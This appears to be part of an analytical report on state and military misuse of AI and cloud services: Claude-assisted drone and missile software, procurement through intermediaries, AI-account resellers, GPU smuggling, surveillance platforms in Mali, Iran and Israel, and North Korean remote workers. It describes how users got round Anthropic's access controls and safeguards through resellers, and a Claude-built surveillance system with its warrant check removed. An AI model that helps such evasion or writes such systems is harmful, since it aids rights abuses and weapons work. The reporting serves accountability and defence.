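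Performance fell quickly as conditions became more realistic. When the vehicle's colour blended into the background, only Opus 5 hit it, on 8% of launches, and no model could reliably hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, evading or surrounded by decoys. Dropping a weight on a stationary target was much easier, and even Kimi K3 succeeded on 83% of flights. When the target was weaving and the wind was gusting, Opus 5 succeeded 28% of the time and every other model 7% or less.

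A third task was to navigate while satellite positioning failed or gave false readings, as often happens over Ukraine. When the signal simply dropped out, Opus 5 finished within five metres of its destination on about a third of flights. No model succeeded in the hardest setting, which combined a long route with repeated false signals.

These tests are better at comparing models than at predicting battlefield results. Anthropic acknowledges that nothing replaces testing on hardware and that it did not measure uplift directly, but it calls the results a floor because the models worked without internet access, ready-made solutions or a human partner. This argument is persuasive for the software task but less so for the finished weapon, because the simulated camera images were far simpler than real ones and the test excluded faulty parts, bad wiring and unreliable explosives.

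The targeting tests are a poor match for the four weapons cases. They involve finding people in large cities, which is closer to police surveillance, whereas the Taiwan scenario listed military sites such as air bases and missile batteries. The drone scores also don't show how much help GTG-27005 received. The threat report says the misuse cases involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but doesn't specify which versions were used in the weapons cases, and the gap between Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 in the table is very large.

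### How much Claude helped

According to Anthropic, the four actors already had access to the hardware and knew how to work with it. They used Claude to build and refine the software. Uplift in these cases therefore means doing a familiar job faster or with fewer people, and there is no sign that Claude enabled novices to engineer weapons.

If the Yemeni cell was Houthi, it belonged to a movement that had already fired missiles and drones at targets up to 2,600 kilometres away, according to XCEPT, a research programme on cross-border conflict. The stated range goal for the ballistic missile was no farther than that. XCEPT adds that the Houthis make many of their systems inside Yemen from smuggled and imported components. The Stimson Center, a US think tank, says that domestic assembly needs such imports at every level. Claude can write control software, but it cannot supply missing engines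 or sensors. Using it would make such a group less reliant on foreign engineers or on its own few specialists, who could be killed or recruited by a rival.

The Russian case offers the best evidence of how quickly people can write weapons software with AI. A small team of freelancers began in mid-May, and the threat report covers activity that Anthropic stopped by August, so they wrote software for coordination, guidance, target recognition and sensing in at most three and a half months. It is unknown how well any of it would have worked in flight, or how long the same people would have taken without AI.

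Claude saved labour in the Chinese cases, but China has plenty of engineers. The long proposal and the 12 versions of the planning software show how much the actors produced, but reveal little about its military value. The actor behind the planning software also connected it to another AI model that the actor ran on an internal network. BladeAI's product is a further sign that Chinese developers can build such tools openly, though the coverage does not identify the AI model it used.

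Chinese military researchers used Claude, an American service that forbade their work. Tom's Hardware guesses that Claude was better or more convenient for coding, and that its English-language training may have given it more knowledge of American weapons. The choice is some evidence of uplift, since people who risk a ban presumably benefit from the service. But convenience would be enough to explain the choice, so it doesn't show that they needed Claude.

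Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Reuters that models from a year earlier would not have been as good at optimising a drone or a missile's software (*Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026). The differences between models in the drone tests make this believable, although the tests did not include models from a year earlier. Better models should make this kind of help more valuable, but they also make past cases a weaker guide to future ones.

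None of the four cases shows a weapon in service, but this is limited reassurance because weapons usually take years to develop and Anthropic saw only months of work. The failed rocket test is also ambiguous, since Anthropic does not say whether the software or the hardware was at fault, and well-funded weapons programmes with experienced staff also lose test rockets. The cell had at least got far enough to launch a rocket and start diagnosing the failure the same day.

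## Trading firms and resellers that hide a military customer

Weapons programmes need to buy sensors, computer chips and, increasingly, access to AI models. Governments restrict the sale of many such goods to Russia and China, and Anthropic does not offer Claude in either country. A military buyer can get round these limits by ordering through a distributor in a third country, a shell company or a reseller of AI accounts. Many cases of such buying are documented, but it is much harder to establish how much of it is for armies.

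### A Moscow buyer and German magnetometers

Anthropic's threat report describes two weapons-related cases that did not involve writing weapons software. In one, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau (GTG-27006) used Claude to research purchases and draft the paperwork. Three of the manager's five lines of work were imports through Chinese suppliers: German-made magnetometers, several thousand space-grade wafers for solar cells, and oxygen systems for aircrew. The other two were a contract to build a hospital for a Russian National Guard unit and the purchase of computer and encryption systems through a Russian state platform for defence buying.

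The magnetometers were three-axis fluxgate models, which measure the strength and direction of a magnetic field. Laboratories use them to check for stray fields around sensitive medical equipment, and armed forces use them to navigate and to find metal objects such as mines. The manager wanted to buy them from a distributor in China for a Russian customer, and claimed the customer would use them for civilian biomedical work. Anthropic assesses that the operation as a whole was likely buying for Russian government and defence-industry customers.

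The manager's own briefings to a director are strong evidence of an intent to evade trade controls. In them, the manager cited the relevant European controls, acknowledged that direct supply was blocked and proposed bringing the goods in through a "sanctions-neutral jurisdiction". The evidence about the final use is weaker. The manager cited contracts with government or defence customers for some orders, but for others Anthropic could not confirm whether the final customer had any such connection. The evasion does not prove that the biomedical explanation was false, because a civilian laboratory in Russia might also need an indirect route to get German instruments. But the same person was buying for the National Guard and through a defence platform. The manager also wrote to suppliers on behalf of an unnamed research organisation, whereas a hospital or university with a real medical project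 would normally want to give its name.

Claude found intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong that could obtain European products, and drafted requests for quotes in English, Chinese and Russian. It also wrote specifications for Russian government tenders and calculated each middleman's markup. Together with software agents that operated a web browser, it collected prices for about 40 items per tender, merged the spreadsheets and updated the manager's project-management tools. Claude's help mostly saved office labour, since Anthropic says this would otherwise have taken a procurement clerk a lot of manual work.

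Any purchasing department asks for quotes, prepares tender documents and looks up suppliers, so each request looked mundane. Anthropic says this makes such cases particularly hard to identify. The manager also used Claude to change the recipient of an order already described as shipped, but this happens in honest trade too. The suspicious part was the combination of an unnamed buyer, a route from Germany to Russia through China, a late change of recipient and a memo on avoiding European controls. No supplier could have noticed all of this. The German manufacturer would have known only about a sale to a Chinese distributor, and the distributor only about a customer in Russia. Anthropic could link these facts because the manager used the same account for the purchasing and the incriminating briefings, which a more careful buyer would have avoided.

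Russian buyers have long used other firms to hide military customers, without the help of AI. ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists, found that over about a decade Western and Asian companies sold more than $50 million of sonars, underwater robots and other marine technology to a Cypriot firm. The firm was secretly linked to a Russian defence contractor, which wanted the equipment for a seabed system that detects submarines. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2026) reports that Russia adds intermediaries to the supply chain and has goods repackaged to conceal the end user.

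American prosecutors have brought some of these arrangements to court. The Justice Department says Eleview, a company in Virginia, made about 52 shipments to Russia through a firm in Kazakhstan that openly advertised such deliveries. In a separate scheme through Finland, Eleview exported a type of electronic component found in Russian attack drones. A court sentenced the owner to three years in prison and a senior employee to one, and fined the company $125,000. In the GTG-27006 case, by contrast, Anthropic says the manager sought to buy the magnetometers but doesn't describe a completed purchase.

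### A reseller platform for life scientists

Traders can also resell access to an AI model. The platform that gave life-science researchers, some of them at military institutes, covert access to Claude was one such business. Its developer described academic researchers as customers who were sensitive to Claude's refusals, which suggests an ordinary commercial motive of keeping customers happy.

Anthropic calls the people in its biology cases working scientists, does not assert that they intended harm, and withholds their names partly for their safety. It also points out that scientists may not know what their work is for. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, believed they were doing basic or defensive research. A researcher's good faith therefore does not establish the purpose of an institute's work. But not every military institute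 is a weapons laboratory, since armies also study diseases to protect their soldiers.

In a broader search, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity that it associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential. The company concludes that state-linked researchers routinely evade its access controls, but says its cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat enabled by Claude. The platform's business still counts as misuse, whatever its customers intended, because the operator deliberately broke the provider's rules.

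Banning the platform's accounts achieved little because the operator returned within days. Anthropic had also worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the traffic, and shared its findings with other AI companies and governments. The platform's customers continued to reach Claude through partner services, and Claude helped edit the written results of the research. Banning a reseller does not remove the demand, which the same reseller or a competitor can then meet.

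Anthropic found another reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. One customer used Claude through it to draft a complete grant application for a state-associated laboratory in about an hour. Resellers and similar proxy services also provided Claude to a fraudulent dating-app business and to Chinese AI companies that collected its answers to train their own models. Anyone who wants Claude where Anthropic doesn't sell it has to go through an intermediary, so using a reseller is poor evidence of a military purpose.

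Sometimes the middleman hides the supplier from the customer. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. If this is right, a Chinese institute could have used an American model without knowing it, and an investigator who found the requests on Anthropic's service might wrongly accuse the institute of evasion. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, so independent confirmation would be useful.

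### AI chips bought through shell companies

Developers train and run large AI models on specialised processors called GPUs, and the most sought-after ones come from the American company Nvidia. Exporters need a US licence to send its advanced chips to China but not to Malaysia or Singapore, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). A smuggler can therefore buy chips in the United States, name a customer in Southeast Asia and forward them from there to China.

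Hao Global, a Texas company, is one of the better documented cases because the company and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. The Justice Department says that between October 2024 and May 2025 Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. CyberScoop, citing the plea agreement, reports that the company sold that amount of chips to Chinese businesses. The Justice Department's wording is safer because it includes attempted exports and so doesn't imply that all the chips arrived.

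Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in charge, said Hao Global was a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources" (Dennis, 2026, *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*). Hsu bought the chips from a supplier in North Carolina and shipped them under labels such as "adapter modules". FOX 26 Houston's *Feds say Houston-linked ‘Operation Gatekeeper’ broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline* reports that some participants bought the chips and others allegedly disguised and repackaged them. Prosecutors traced more than $50 million in wire transfers back to China. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, with sentencing set for 18 February 2026.

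Other prosecutions describe similar methods, though most of what is known about them comes from charges that the defendants may contest.

| Case | Visible business | Quantity | Legal step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, Texas | A company with almost no assets | At least $160 million of chips, exported or attempted | Guilty pleas, October 2025 |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | An estate agency | 400 A100 chips exported; 50 H200 chips stopped | Four people charged, November 2025 |
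| Thai server orders | Two companies based in Thailand | 750 servers worth about $170 million, then 500 more; neither order completed | Three people charged, March 2026 |
| Supermicro servers | A pass-through firm in Southeast Asia | $510 million of servers sent on to China | Three people charged |
| Earthmade Computer, California | A computer company | More than $300 million of servers | Owner charged, autumn 2026 |

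Janford Realtor most closely fits the description of a front company. The Justice Department charged two US citizens and two Chinese nationals in that case. The US attorney called the business "a complete front" that did no real estate work at its address, according to FOX 13 News' *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*. Early reports differed on whether the 50 H200 chips reached China. Maruccia, in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, reported that the group had succeeded in shipping them, while Dennis says agents stopped them.

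The Thai orders failed before any equipment shipped. The buyer certified that the servers were not meant for China and paid more than $20 million towards them, but the chip maker could not verify that they had a legitimate user in Thailand. Prosecutors say the three defendants discussed "fake" corporate niceties in text messages, according to Help Net Security's *Mission to smuggle $170 million worth of AI tech to China collapsed* (2026). The case is some evidence that customer checks can work, at least when an order is large enough that somebody looks into it.

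Dennis puts the total for the other four cases at roughly $974 million. This figure is imprecise because it adds the value of servers and chips to the wire payments in the Florida case and includes exports that were only attempted. An Nvidia spokesman told reporters that the size and complexity of data centres make smuggling for them extremely difficult and risky, and that the company does not support or repair restricted products. Hsu's guilty plea shows that people were willing to pay large sums despite these obstacles.

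Penalties have varied widely. In June 2026 a California court sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). Companies have faced large financial penalties. Fortune (2026) reports nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over 12 months for illegal sales of semiconductor technology to China. More than half came from one civil penalty against Applied Materials, a maker of chip-making machines, which had shipped equipment through a Korean subsidiary.

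The chip cases offer much more evidence of where the goods went than of who used them. CyberScoop describes Hao Global's customers as Chinese businesses. The Earthmade indictment alleges that the owner, Greg Lui, sold servers to the Chinese government. According to the Los Angeles Times, prosecutors cite an order for 27 servers recorded as going to Kuala Lumpur, and an email in which an alleged conspirator told a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China. This is good evidence of the route, but "the Chinese government" could refer to a civilian agency, such as a weather bureau, as easily as to the military.

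### The accusations against DeepSeek

DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose cheap and capable models attracted worldwide attention in early 2025. In June of that year a senior US official, speaking anonymously, told Reuters that DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to obtain restricted chips, and that it had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800 chips, a less powerful version that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. DeepSeek had earlier stated in a technical report that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

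An anonymous statement is much weaker evidence than a guilty plea. DeepSeek's account of one training run does not settle the matter either, because a company can own chips it does not mention. Maruccia repeats a claim that smuggled chips contributed to DeepSeek's progress but names no source. The claims about chips and about military help also need separate proof, because a company could train a consumer chatbot on smuggled chips or serve an army with chips it bought legally.

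Anthropic separately alleges that a pool of fraudulent accounts used by the Chinese technology company Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek. If so, DeepSeek reached an American model through a middleman. Anthropic presents this as an attempt to copy Claude's abilities, and the allegation has no bearing on whether DeepSeek works for the army.

### Military suppliers that publish their contracts

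Much of the Chinese army's AI buying involves no shell company. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, studied published contract notices to identify the army's suppliers, and Defense One's *The big threat left out of Xi’s parade* summarises the results. Large state-owned companies and research institutions still receive most of the business. But CSET found a growing group of smaller "nontraditional vendors", mostly founded after 2010, that sell commercial technology with military uses and do not report state ownership on their websites.

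These vendors include iFlytek, which makes speech-translation apps, and PIESAT, which sells satellite mapping data and won an award for a system to train drone operators. Beijing SOUVI Information Technology received contracts for software that could let one person with little training steer a swarm of drones. Another private company, Tengden, supplied the army with a complete large drone, which CSET calls one of the first known cases of its kind.

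CSET also found that the vast majority of the nontraditional vendors and research institutions in its data are not under US sanctions. This does not support Defense One's conclusion that China is tricking consumers around the world into strengthening its army. A company that takes an army contract and appears in a public notice has not hidden its customer, and the lack of sanctions may mean only that American officials have not yet sanctioned it. Such a company can still offer some of the advantages of cover without anyone lying, because a foreign investor or parts supplier who does not read Chinese procurement notices will see only the civilian product.

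US officials regard this overlap as deliberate policy under military-civil fusion, China's strategy of drawing on civilian companies, universities and research for national defence. In an August 2025 report cited by Asia Times, the State Department accuses China of using civilian access to foreign investment, joint ventures and academic partnerships to acquire technology and then passing it to the army. On this view, a chip sold to any Chinese business could end up in military hands, which is why prosecutors treat all such exports as a security matter. The view helps explain the law, but it is not evidence that a particular chip reached the army. China's economic plan for 2026 to 2030 doesn't mention military-civil fusion by name but calls for stronger "integrated national strategies". Asia Times reads this as a quieter version of the same approach, perhaps intended to reduce friction with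 Washington.

In 2026 the US Department of Defense put Alibaba, the search company Baidu and the carmaker BYD on its list of Chinese military companies, which now has 188 names. The listing bars them from US defence contracts and research funding but has no immediate effect on ordinary trade. Alibaba and WuXi AppTec, a pharmaceutical services company, rejected the American claims and said they operate independently of the army. The Chinese embassy in Washington accused the United States of misusing national security to justify discrimination against foreign businesses.

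Asia Times points out that the US armed forces also depend on private AI companies. Claude became the Department of Defense's most widely deployed advanced model, and American forces used it in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. Military work therefore doesn't prove that an AI company in either country is deceiving anyone.

A White House memo alleges that Alibaba gave the Chinese military access to customers' IP addresses, payment records and Wi-Fi information, according to the Financial Times, as cited by Asia Times. The memo also alleges that employees passed on knowledge of unpatched software flaws. Alibaba called the claims a malicious public-relations effort to damage US–China trade relations. If the allegations are true, Alibaba's customers were unknowingly giving information to the military. CSET's findings rest on public notices, but the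 memo relies on secret intelligence, so outsiders cannot check either the accusation or Alibaba's denial.

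## State surveillance built by a private contractor and on a commercial cloud: Mali and Israel

Governments also use private technology businesses for surveillance. In Mali, a consultant working for the intelligence service used a single personal AI subscription to produce the software for a national wiretapping system. In Israel, a military intelligence unit reportedly kept recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on servers rented from Microsoft. Unlike the Malian service, Israel's defence ministry was a customer in its own name, and the dispute is over what it stored and how much Microsoft knew.

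### Lakana 360

Lakana 360 is a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, the Agence Nationale de la Sécurité d'État (ANSE). A military junta led by General Assimi Goita governs the country (Africanews, *Mali's information war is increasingly being shaped by AI*, 2026). Anthropic attributes the software to a single Claude subscriber (GTG-50027), probably an independent consultant in the capital, Bamako, who worked with the ANSE.

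The platform covers roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile operators. Its lowest layer collects call records, text messages and voice calls. Other functions use this material to work out who people are and what they are doing:

- It recognises a speaker's voice across different SIM cards, so changing cards no longer hides a caller.
- It flags people who use encryption or a VPN, a service that conceals internet traffic. Taking precautions therefore attracts attention.
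- It infers secret meetings and keeps watch lists of people tied to areas on a map.
- It matches individuals against the national biometric civil registry and other state records.
- A language model writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number that an ANSE officer enters.

Malian law requires a court order for the disclosure of certain surveillance records. The consultant had Claude remove the warrant requirement from the component that writes the dossiers. That component became a "national pipeline", with the legal check off by default and no time limit on keeping the data. The law still applies, but a check in the software makes an officer get the order before continuing and leaves a record if the officer lies about having one. Anthropic reports this change only for the dossier component and does not say what checks the others have.

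Claude did most of the project's engineering, including designing the software, but did not analyse the dossiers. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) concludes that the barriers to spying on dissidents and journalists are falling as models improve. The Malian case supports this for programming, although Anthropic does not say how long the work took or how many engineers it would otherwise have needed. The platform would also be useless without a feed from the three phone networks, which Claude could not supply and a consultant could hardly have obtained without the state's help.

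Anthropic banned the account, but Lakana 360 kept running because the ANSE had installed it on its own premises, where the language model that writes the dossiers also runs. The ban stopped the consultant from using Claude for more design work, but it didn't stop the dossiers, since the platform didn't rely on Claude to write them. The ANSE still has the code and can hire another programmer or use another company's model to maintain it.

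Anthropic is the only source for most of this. It says in one place that the platform monitors the 25 million cards and in another that the platform can surveil communications on all the networks, so it is unclear how much of the country's traffic the ANSE actually captures.

### An Iranian account with ordinary office work

Anthropic found a second account that was used both for routine programming and to design domestic surveillance software. Its user, GTG-30005, used Claude to develop enterprise software for Iranian state systems. This work included designing components of a mass-surveillance platform that combined automatic licence-plate recognition with the interception of identifiers from mobile devices. Together, these could link a car to the phones inside it and show who was travelling, even if the car was borrowed.

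The same operator built tools to analyse the 244 members of a private Telegram group, and used Claude to recommend targets among US naval forces in the region. Anthropic banned the account but does not say whether anyone completed the surveillance platform. Such a platform consists largely of databases, search pages and user permissions, which any large office also needs, so many of the requests would have looked normal.

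### Unit 8200 and Microsoft Azure

Unit 8200 is the Israeli army's signals-intelligence unit, comparable to the US National Security Agency. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call jointly reported that the unit had moved recordings of millions of calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank onto Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The reporters interviewed 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. The Guardian also obtained internal Microsoft documents.

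The unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects. Yossi Sariel, who took command in 2021, wanted to store the calls of the whole population. He met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, late that year, and Microsoft engineers then helped the unit build a separate area within Azure. Sources described the goal as "a million calls an hour". By July 2025 the Israeli military had about 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, or about 200 million hours of audio. This is an upper limit for the calls stored there, because dozens of other army units also bought Microsoft's cloud services.

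It is unclear how much the unit needed Microsoft. One source familiar with the project said buying servers and processors would have been significantly cheaper, and others disliked keeping secrets abroad. Israel's Justice Ministry had warned in 2022 that human rights laws in France and Germany could lead to orders restricting the service.

Three Israeli intelligence sources said the army had used the archive to plan lethal air strikes in Gaza and often as a basis for arrests in the West Bank. An officer who had served there said that when the army had no good enough reason to arrest someone, the archive was where "they find the excuse". Several sources insisted that the archive had saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks. All of them spoke anonymously, and their accounts include no cases that an outsider could check.

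The Israeli army said it works with civilian companies under legally supervised agreements and within international law. After publication, it added that Microsoft had never worked with it on storing or processing data. This is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft found the following month, unless the army meant only that Microsoft's staff did not handle the data.

### What Microsoft found and switched off

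Microsoft (2025) announced in May that it had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza or that the ministry had broken its terms of service. After the August articles, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate further. On 25 September the company's president gave staff the interim findings in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025). He wrote that there was evidence supporting "elements of The Guardian's reporting", including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled specific subscriptions, including some storage and AI services used by one unit. It continued to provide other products, and Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025) says the company is still a key supplier to the army.

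The investigators could confirm that the ministry had used storage in the place the reporters named, but not that the files were phone calls. They read Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages, and never opened the ministry's files. AP News' *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) reported that the review had determined that Microsoft's products were helping to carry out mass surveillance of Palestinians, which is more than Smith said. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company gave the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms. Microsoft does not report that the ministry did so.

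### Storing calls and analysing them

Storing recordings doesn't require AI, and an officer who already has a suspect can find and listen to the relevant file. AI becomes useful when the archive is too large for people to listen to. Software can then transcribe speech, translate it and pick out the calls or people that deserve attention. The evidence is weaker for the later steps in this sequence.

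The leaked documents, the intelligence sources and Microsoft's business records all support the claim that the military stored data on a large scale. Microsoft also acknowledges that it sold the ministry AI services, including translation, and that they were used, but it has not confirmed what material the ministry processed with them. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) says the army reportedly used Azure to transcribe and translate material from mass surveillance.

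Israel appears to have scored people with its own software. Unit 8200 built a system called "noisy message" that rates Palestinians' text messages by how dangerous they seem, and +972 Magazine does not say that it runs on Azure. According to The New Arab's *Microsoft cuts Israeli access products over Gaza surveillance*, the army cross-checks intelligence with in-house AI systems for targeting air strikes. One of these, Lavender, reportedly scored people from 0 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, based partly on intercepted calls. The army says such systems assist analysts and do not replace human decisions. A call stored on Azure could thus have contributed to an air strike through software that Microsoft neither made nor ran. A mistranslated call could have contributed to a mistaken strike.

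Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, so the alleged archive would violate them. The archive would count as misuse of AI only where the unit ran AI services on the calls.

### What has followed

The unit reportedly moved the data out of the Netherlands soon after the articles appeared. According to Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*, sources thought the data might be going to Amazon Web Services, but neither Amazon nor the army responded to requests for comment. In October 2025, a group of human rights organisations published a letter asking Microsoft to suspend all business that contributed to grave abuses by Israeli authorities (Human Rights Watch's *Palestine Microsoft should avoid contributing to rights abuses* (2025)).

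Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, left in May 2026 after an internal investigation. The Israeli newspaper Globes, cited by The Decoder, reported that Microsoft had examined whether its Israeli subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about the defence ministry's use of its systems. Microsoft published its final summary a few weeks later, with unchanged findings and no mention of any departures. It promised stricter checks before signing national-security contracts and opened a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. The ministry has meanwhile moved much of its cloud work to Amazon and Google.

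444's *Guardian* (2026), a Hungarian summary of a later Guardian investigation, reports that an Israeli army department known as Rolling Stone uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians in early 2024 to use Rekognition, Amazon's facial-recognition service. This is a more direct use of commercial AI than storing calls, because recognising faces is itself the analysis. A small group of soldiers also worked at AWS's Tel Aviv offices on improving face recognition for Gaza, though it is not known whether the army used the results.

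Amazon said it cannot see exactly what customers use its cloud for. But the department had told Amazon about the upload in advance, according to *The Cloud Behind the Genocide* (2026), whose title reflects a UN commission's finding of genocide, which Israel rejects. Both statements may be true, because Amazon could have learned from the department what its own monitoring did not show. Amazon also had less freedom to act than Microsoft. Project Nimbus, Amazon's contract with Israel, reportedly forbids the company from unilaterally cutting off a state customer, even one that breaks Amazon's terms of use.

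### What each provider could see

| Provider and customer | What the provider could see | What it could not see or did not examine | Result of cutting off service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Malian consultant | Design requests and the code Claude wrote | Intercepted calls and finished dossiers in Mali | Design work stopped; the platform kept running |
| Anthropic and GTG-30005 | Ordinary state software work alongside surveillance components | The finished platform, if there was one | Account closed; fate of the platform unknown |
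| Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Subscriptions, storage use and its own staff's messages | The contents of the files | The unit lost some services and reportedly moved its data |
| Amazon and Rolling Stone | Advance notice of the photographs | The exact use, according to Amazon | Contract reportedly bars a cut-off |

Anthropic could see the customer's purpose most clearly, because a customer who wants software designed has to explain what it should do. As in the weapons cases, though, it could not see what happened offline. Microsoft had the files on its computers but had promised customers not to look inside them. That promise is reasonable, since hospitals and newspapers also use cloud storage and would not want Microsoft reading their records. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of this promise.

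Microsoft's staff may still have known enough to be suspicious. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that the unit was not supposed to tell Microsoft exactly what the data was. But executives at the Israeli subsidiary heard that the unit had run out of server space and that the files were audio, and the source thought this made the contents obvious. Some of the engineers on the project had served in Unit 8200. Microsoft says it never knew that anyone was using its services to surveil civilians. That could be true of headquarters if local staff guessed the purpose and did not report it.

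Anthropic did not always stop the requests it could see. In another Iranian case, GTG-34007, Claude refused explicit requests to profile people, but Anthropic's safeguards let through many requests for the software that would do the profiling.

### Surveillance as a means of keeping power

Surveillance helps people who already hold power keep it, unlike an AI-enabled coup, which changes who holds power. A security service that can read messages and track phones can find the organisers of a protest before it happens, then detain or threaten them. Other people hear about this and become afraid to call one another. Opponents who cannot organise have little chance of winning an election or holding a large protest, so the government can stay in power without suspending the constitution.

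Cases in Anthropic's threat report illustrate several of these steps. A police academy student in China used Claude to name ten private citizens for "control", which included intercepting petitioners and summoning people for coercive talks. An Iranian security organisation claimed to have surveilled and profiled 6,388 people in one year. It and a linked unit also vetted candidates for official positions, which can keep opponents out of the state. AI reduces the staff needed for such work, which also leaves fewer people who might refuse an order. Anthropic says that a Chinese religious-affairs intelligence unit that once had many teams of analysts is now a single office producing thousands of investigations a month.

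This evidence covers tools, target lists and stated purposes, but does not show whether the tools kept any government in power longer. The US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists, but Anthropic does not link any of these cases to a Lakana 360 dossier. An article in Small Wars Journal (2025) asserts that Russia and China design surveillance models to entrench authoritarian control, which is a claim about intent. Measuring the effect would require comparing similar governments with and without such systems. Even that could mislead, because a government that fears a revolt has more reason to buy surveillance.

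Mali also provides some evidence that such surveillance has limits. Jihadist insurgents blockaded Bamako's fuel supply, and *The Eyes See, the Hands Do* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) argues that Russia's Africa Corps misread them because it had plenty of technical intelligence but too few human sources. The article is about the Russian force, not Lakana 360, but it suggests that a platform like Lakana 360 could work better against a journalist in the capital than against an armed movement in the countryside, even though the movement may be the greater danger to the junta.

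The Israeli case fits this pattern less well. Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank do not vote in Israeli elections, so watching them does little directly to protect an Israeli government from its own voters. Surveillance there may instead strengthen military control of territory. One intelligence officer said enthusiasm for storing Gaza's calls grew once the army expected to control the territory long-term, as it does the West Bank.

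## North Korean workers hired by foreign companies under false identities

A company can also provide cover without knowing it. The FBI says North Korea has deployed thousands of computer workers to take remote jobs at foreign companies under false names. They log in from places such as China, Russia and Laos while their employers believe they live in the United States, and the North Korean government keeps most of their pay. In The World's *How North Korean agents infiltrated the Canadian government as its workers* (2026), the Canadian journalist Mark Kelley explains that the workers must get a job, keep it and actually do it.

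### From a borrowed name to a salary

Most of the names and addresses that North Korean workers give employers belong to other people, according to an FBI notice described in *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (Help Net Security, 2026). Some of these people rent out their names for a share of the earnings, while others don't know their names are being used. *Two Americans sentenced to prison for North Korean tech worker scheme* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that members of one conspiracy allegedly used background-check firms to choose Americans to impersonate.

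The workers then use AI to support their false identities. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes workers who had Claude write their professional backgrounds, project portfolios and career histories, and research cultural references. Todd Hemmen, an FBI cyber official quoted in IBTimes UK's *FBI Probe Reveals North Korean IT Contractor Worked for US Federal Agency*, said the workers also use AI to create identity documents.

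The workers then apply for hundreds of jobs, according to Kelley. A chatbot can rewrite the CV and covering letter for each advertisement, a task that is slow for someone writing in a second language.

Software can replace a worker's face and voice with synthetic ones in real time during a video interview. *North Korea's best exploit is your org chart* (Kim, 2026) lists this among the scheme's recent improvements. Workers used Claude to rehearse answers to technical questions and get live help during coding tests. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Nisos infiltrated a cell that used AI in its interviews. But the FBI says workers increasingly pay Americans to appear on camera for them, which suggests synthetic faces are not always good enough.

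Once hired, the worker needs a helper in the United States, known as a facilitator. The employer posts a laptop to the facilitator's address, and the facilitator keeps it switched on and installs software or attaches a device that lets someone abroad control it. The employer's systems then record a login from the United States. A home with many such computers is called a laptop farm. The security company CrowdStrike says the farms solve physical, financial and legal problems that the workers cannot easily overcome from abroad, such as receiving the hardware and passing identity checks. AI has changed this step the least, because a person still has to receive the laptop.

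Once hired, the workers use AI for much of the job. Anthropic judged about 80% of their Claude use to be consistent with active employment. By subject, 61% of the activity concerned the visible parts of websites and apps, 26% general programming, 10% interview preparation and 3% the server side.

Employers pay the wages into accounts that facilitators control, often in the name of a shell company. Other intermediaries convert the money, often into cryptocurrency, and pass it on. Managers supervise the workers. The US Treasury says, for example, that one North Korean in Russia monitors his delegation to make sure it meets its earnings targets.

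Some workers have also copied company data and threatened to publish it unless the employer paid. The FBI reports death threats against former managers and their families after companies fired workers. North Korean hackers also pose as employers. Kim writes that a fake job interview was part of the operation that took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. The FBI blames North Korea for that theft, and North Korea denies it.

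### Christina Chapman's laptop farm

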